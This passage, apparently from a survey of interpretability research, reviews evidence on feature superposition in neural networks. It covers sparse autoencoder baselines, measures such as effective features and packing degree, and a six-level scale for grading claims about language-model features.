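Korznikov and colleagues (2026) raise an even more basic worry, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports their results in detail. They trained sparse autoencoders on real language-model activity but restricted what training could change. In some versions, one of the two sets of weights stayed at its random starting values. In another, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

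| Test | Fully trained | Frozen or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions in words predict the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a fact by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the network's own feature directions. But the restricted versions still learned thresholds and other weights, and the gap between them and the fully trained versions varied between tests. When a probe could use five latents instead of one, full training improved its score by 3% to 8%. Dictionaries with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones in another test, which used a task where GPT-2 has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to.

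Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match among the directions they learned. A third type recovered 99.9% of the true directions in the same setting. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true directions, and the choice of method can greatly affect how many it finds.

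### Counting effective features

If a dictionary did find the real features, it would offer a way to measure superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose dividing the number of *effective features* by the number of units. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of all latent activity over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

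Eight latents with equal shares give F = 8. If four latents have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, F is about 2.6, because rarely or weakly active latents contribute less. The measure is F divided by the number of units N, and values above 1 indicate superposition.

In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. It was at most 1 in compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks and fell when networks were trained with dropout. Training networks to resist deliberately misleading inputs sometimes raised it, even though Elhage and colleagues had found that superposition makes toy networks more vulnerable to such inputs.

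The measure assumes that the latents are the network's features and that their total activity reflects how much of the layer's capacity they use. The first assumption can fail, as it does in the coloured shapes example. For the eight-unit compositional code, a dictionary of colours and shapes gives F/N = 8/8 = 1, but a dictionary with one latent per object gives 16/8 = 2, which wrongly indicates superposition. Splitting would inflate the measure in the same way.

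*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes a stricter measure, the *packing degree*, which is the number of overlapping features that a specified kind of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. If green and red are rare and share a unit, the packing degree is 2 for a decoder with a threshold, and 0 for a linear decoder if the permitted error is below half the variance. To compute it, researchers must know the features and their directions, and they rarely know these in a trained network.

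### How strong is the evidence about language models?

The same survey ranks claims about features on six levels. The levels require different kinds of evidence, and meeting a higher level doesn't necessarily establish the lower ones. The last column summarizes how well the findings reviewed in the survey support each kind of claim about language models.

| Level | What the claim says | Evidence |
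|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The layer contains some information about the feature | Strong for many features |
| 2. Accessibility | A specified kind of decoder recovers it to a stated accuracy | Strong for many features |
| 3. Identification | The direction found is the network's own | Weak |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activity with a reconstruction preserves behaviour | Partial |
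| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour in the claimed way | Good for selected features |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions | Little |

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), leaving about 12 million that were. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images.

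Anthropic hasn't published the size of that layer, but layers in such models typically have thousands of dimensions, so the usable latents far outnumber the dimensions, and at least some of the latents' directions must overlap. But researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a large number of readable directions is weak evidence by itself, since even the 16-unit local code has 65,536 readable sets. This evidence reaches level 2 but not level 3, because nobody has a list of the model's true directions for comparison.

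Templeton and colleagues also changed the model's output by turning up selected latents, which is level 5 evidence for those latents. They chose the examples and adjusted the strength of the changes by hand, so the successes don't show how often this would work for a typical latent. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simple directions learned from labelled examples detected 500 named concepts better than latents did.

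Gurnee and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence of causal effects. For every word or word part in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in a layer that most affects the chance of producing it. There are more of these directions than dimensions in the layer. A combination of 16 of them typically captured only 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's vector for a concept. Yet when the researchers swapped this small part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. The share of variance a direction explains can therefore be a poor guide to its importance. The researchers published the study themselves and used models that outsiders can't examine, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no independent replication.

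Attempts to replace a model's activity with latents have had partial success. Marks and colleagues (2025) explained most of a small language model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement with about 100 latents, whereas explaining half of it with individual units took about 1,500. But removing the part of the activity that the dictionaries had failed to reconstruct severely disrupted the model. Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would cause errors in a bracket-counting circuit, then confirmed it. This is a rare example of level 6 evidence, though it came from a small model trained to have few connections.

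Language models have more readable directions than their layers have dimensions, and some of these directions affect behaviour. This supports superposition but is weaker evidence of composition, because many of the directions may stand for combinations that the dictionary created. To test for composition, researchers could estimate a direction from some combinations, apply it to combinations they had left out, and check that the model's behaviour changes only in the intended way.
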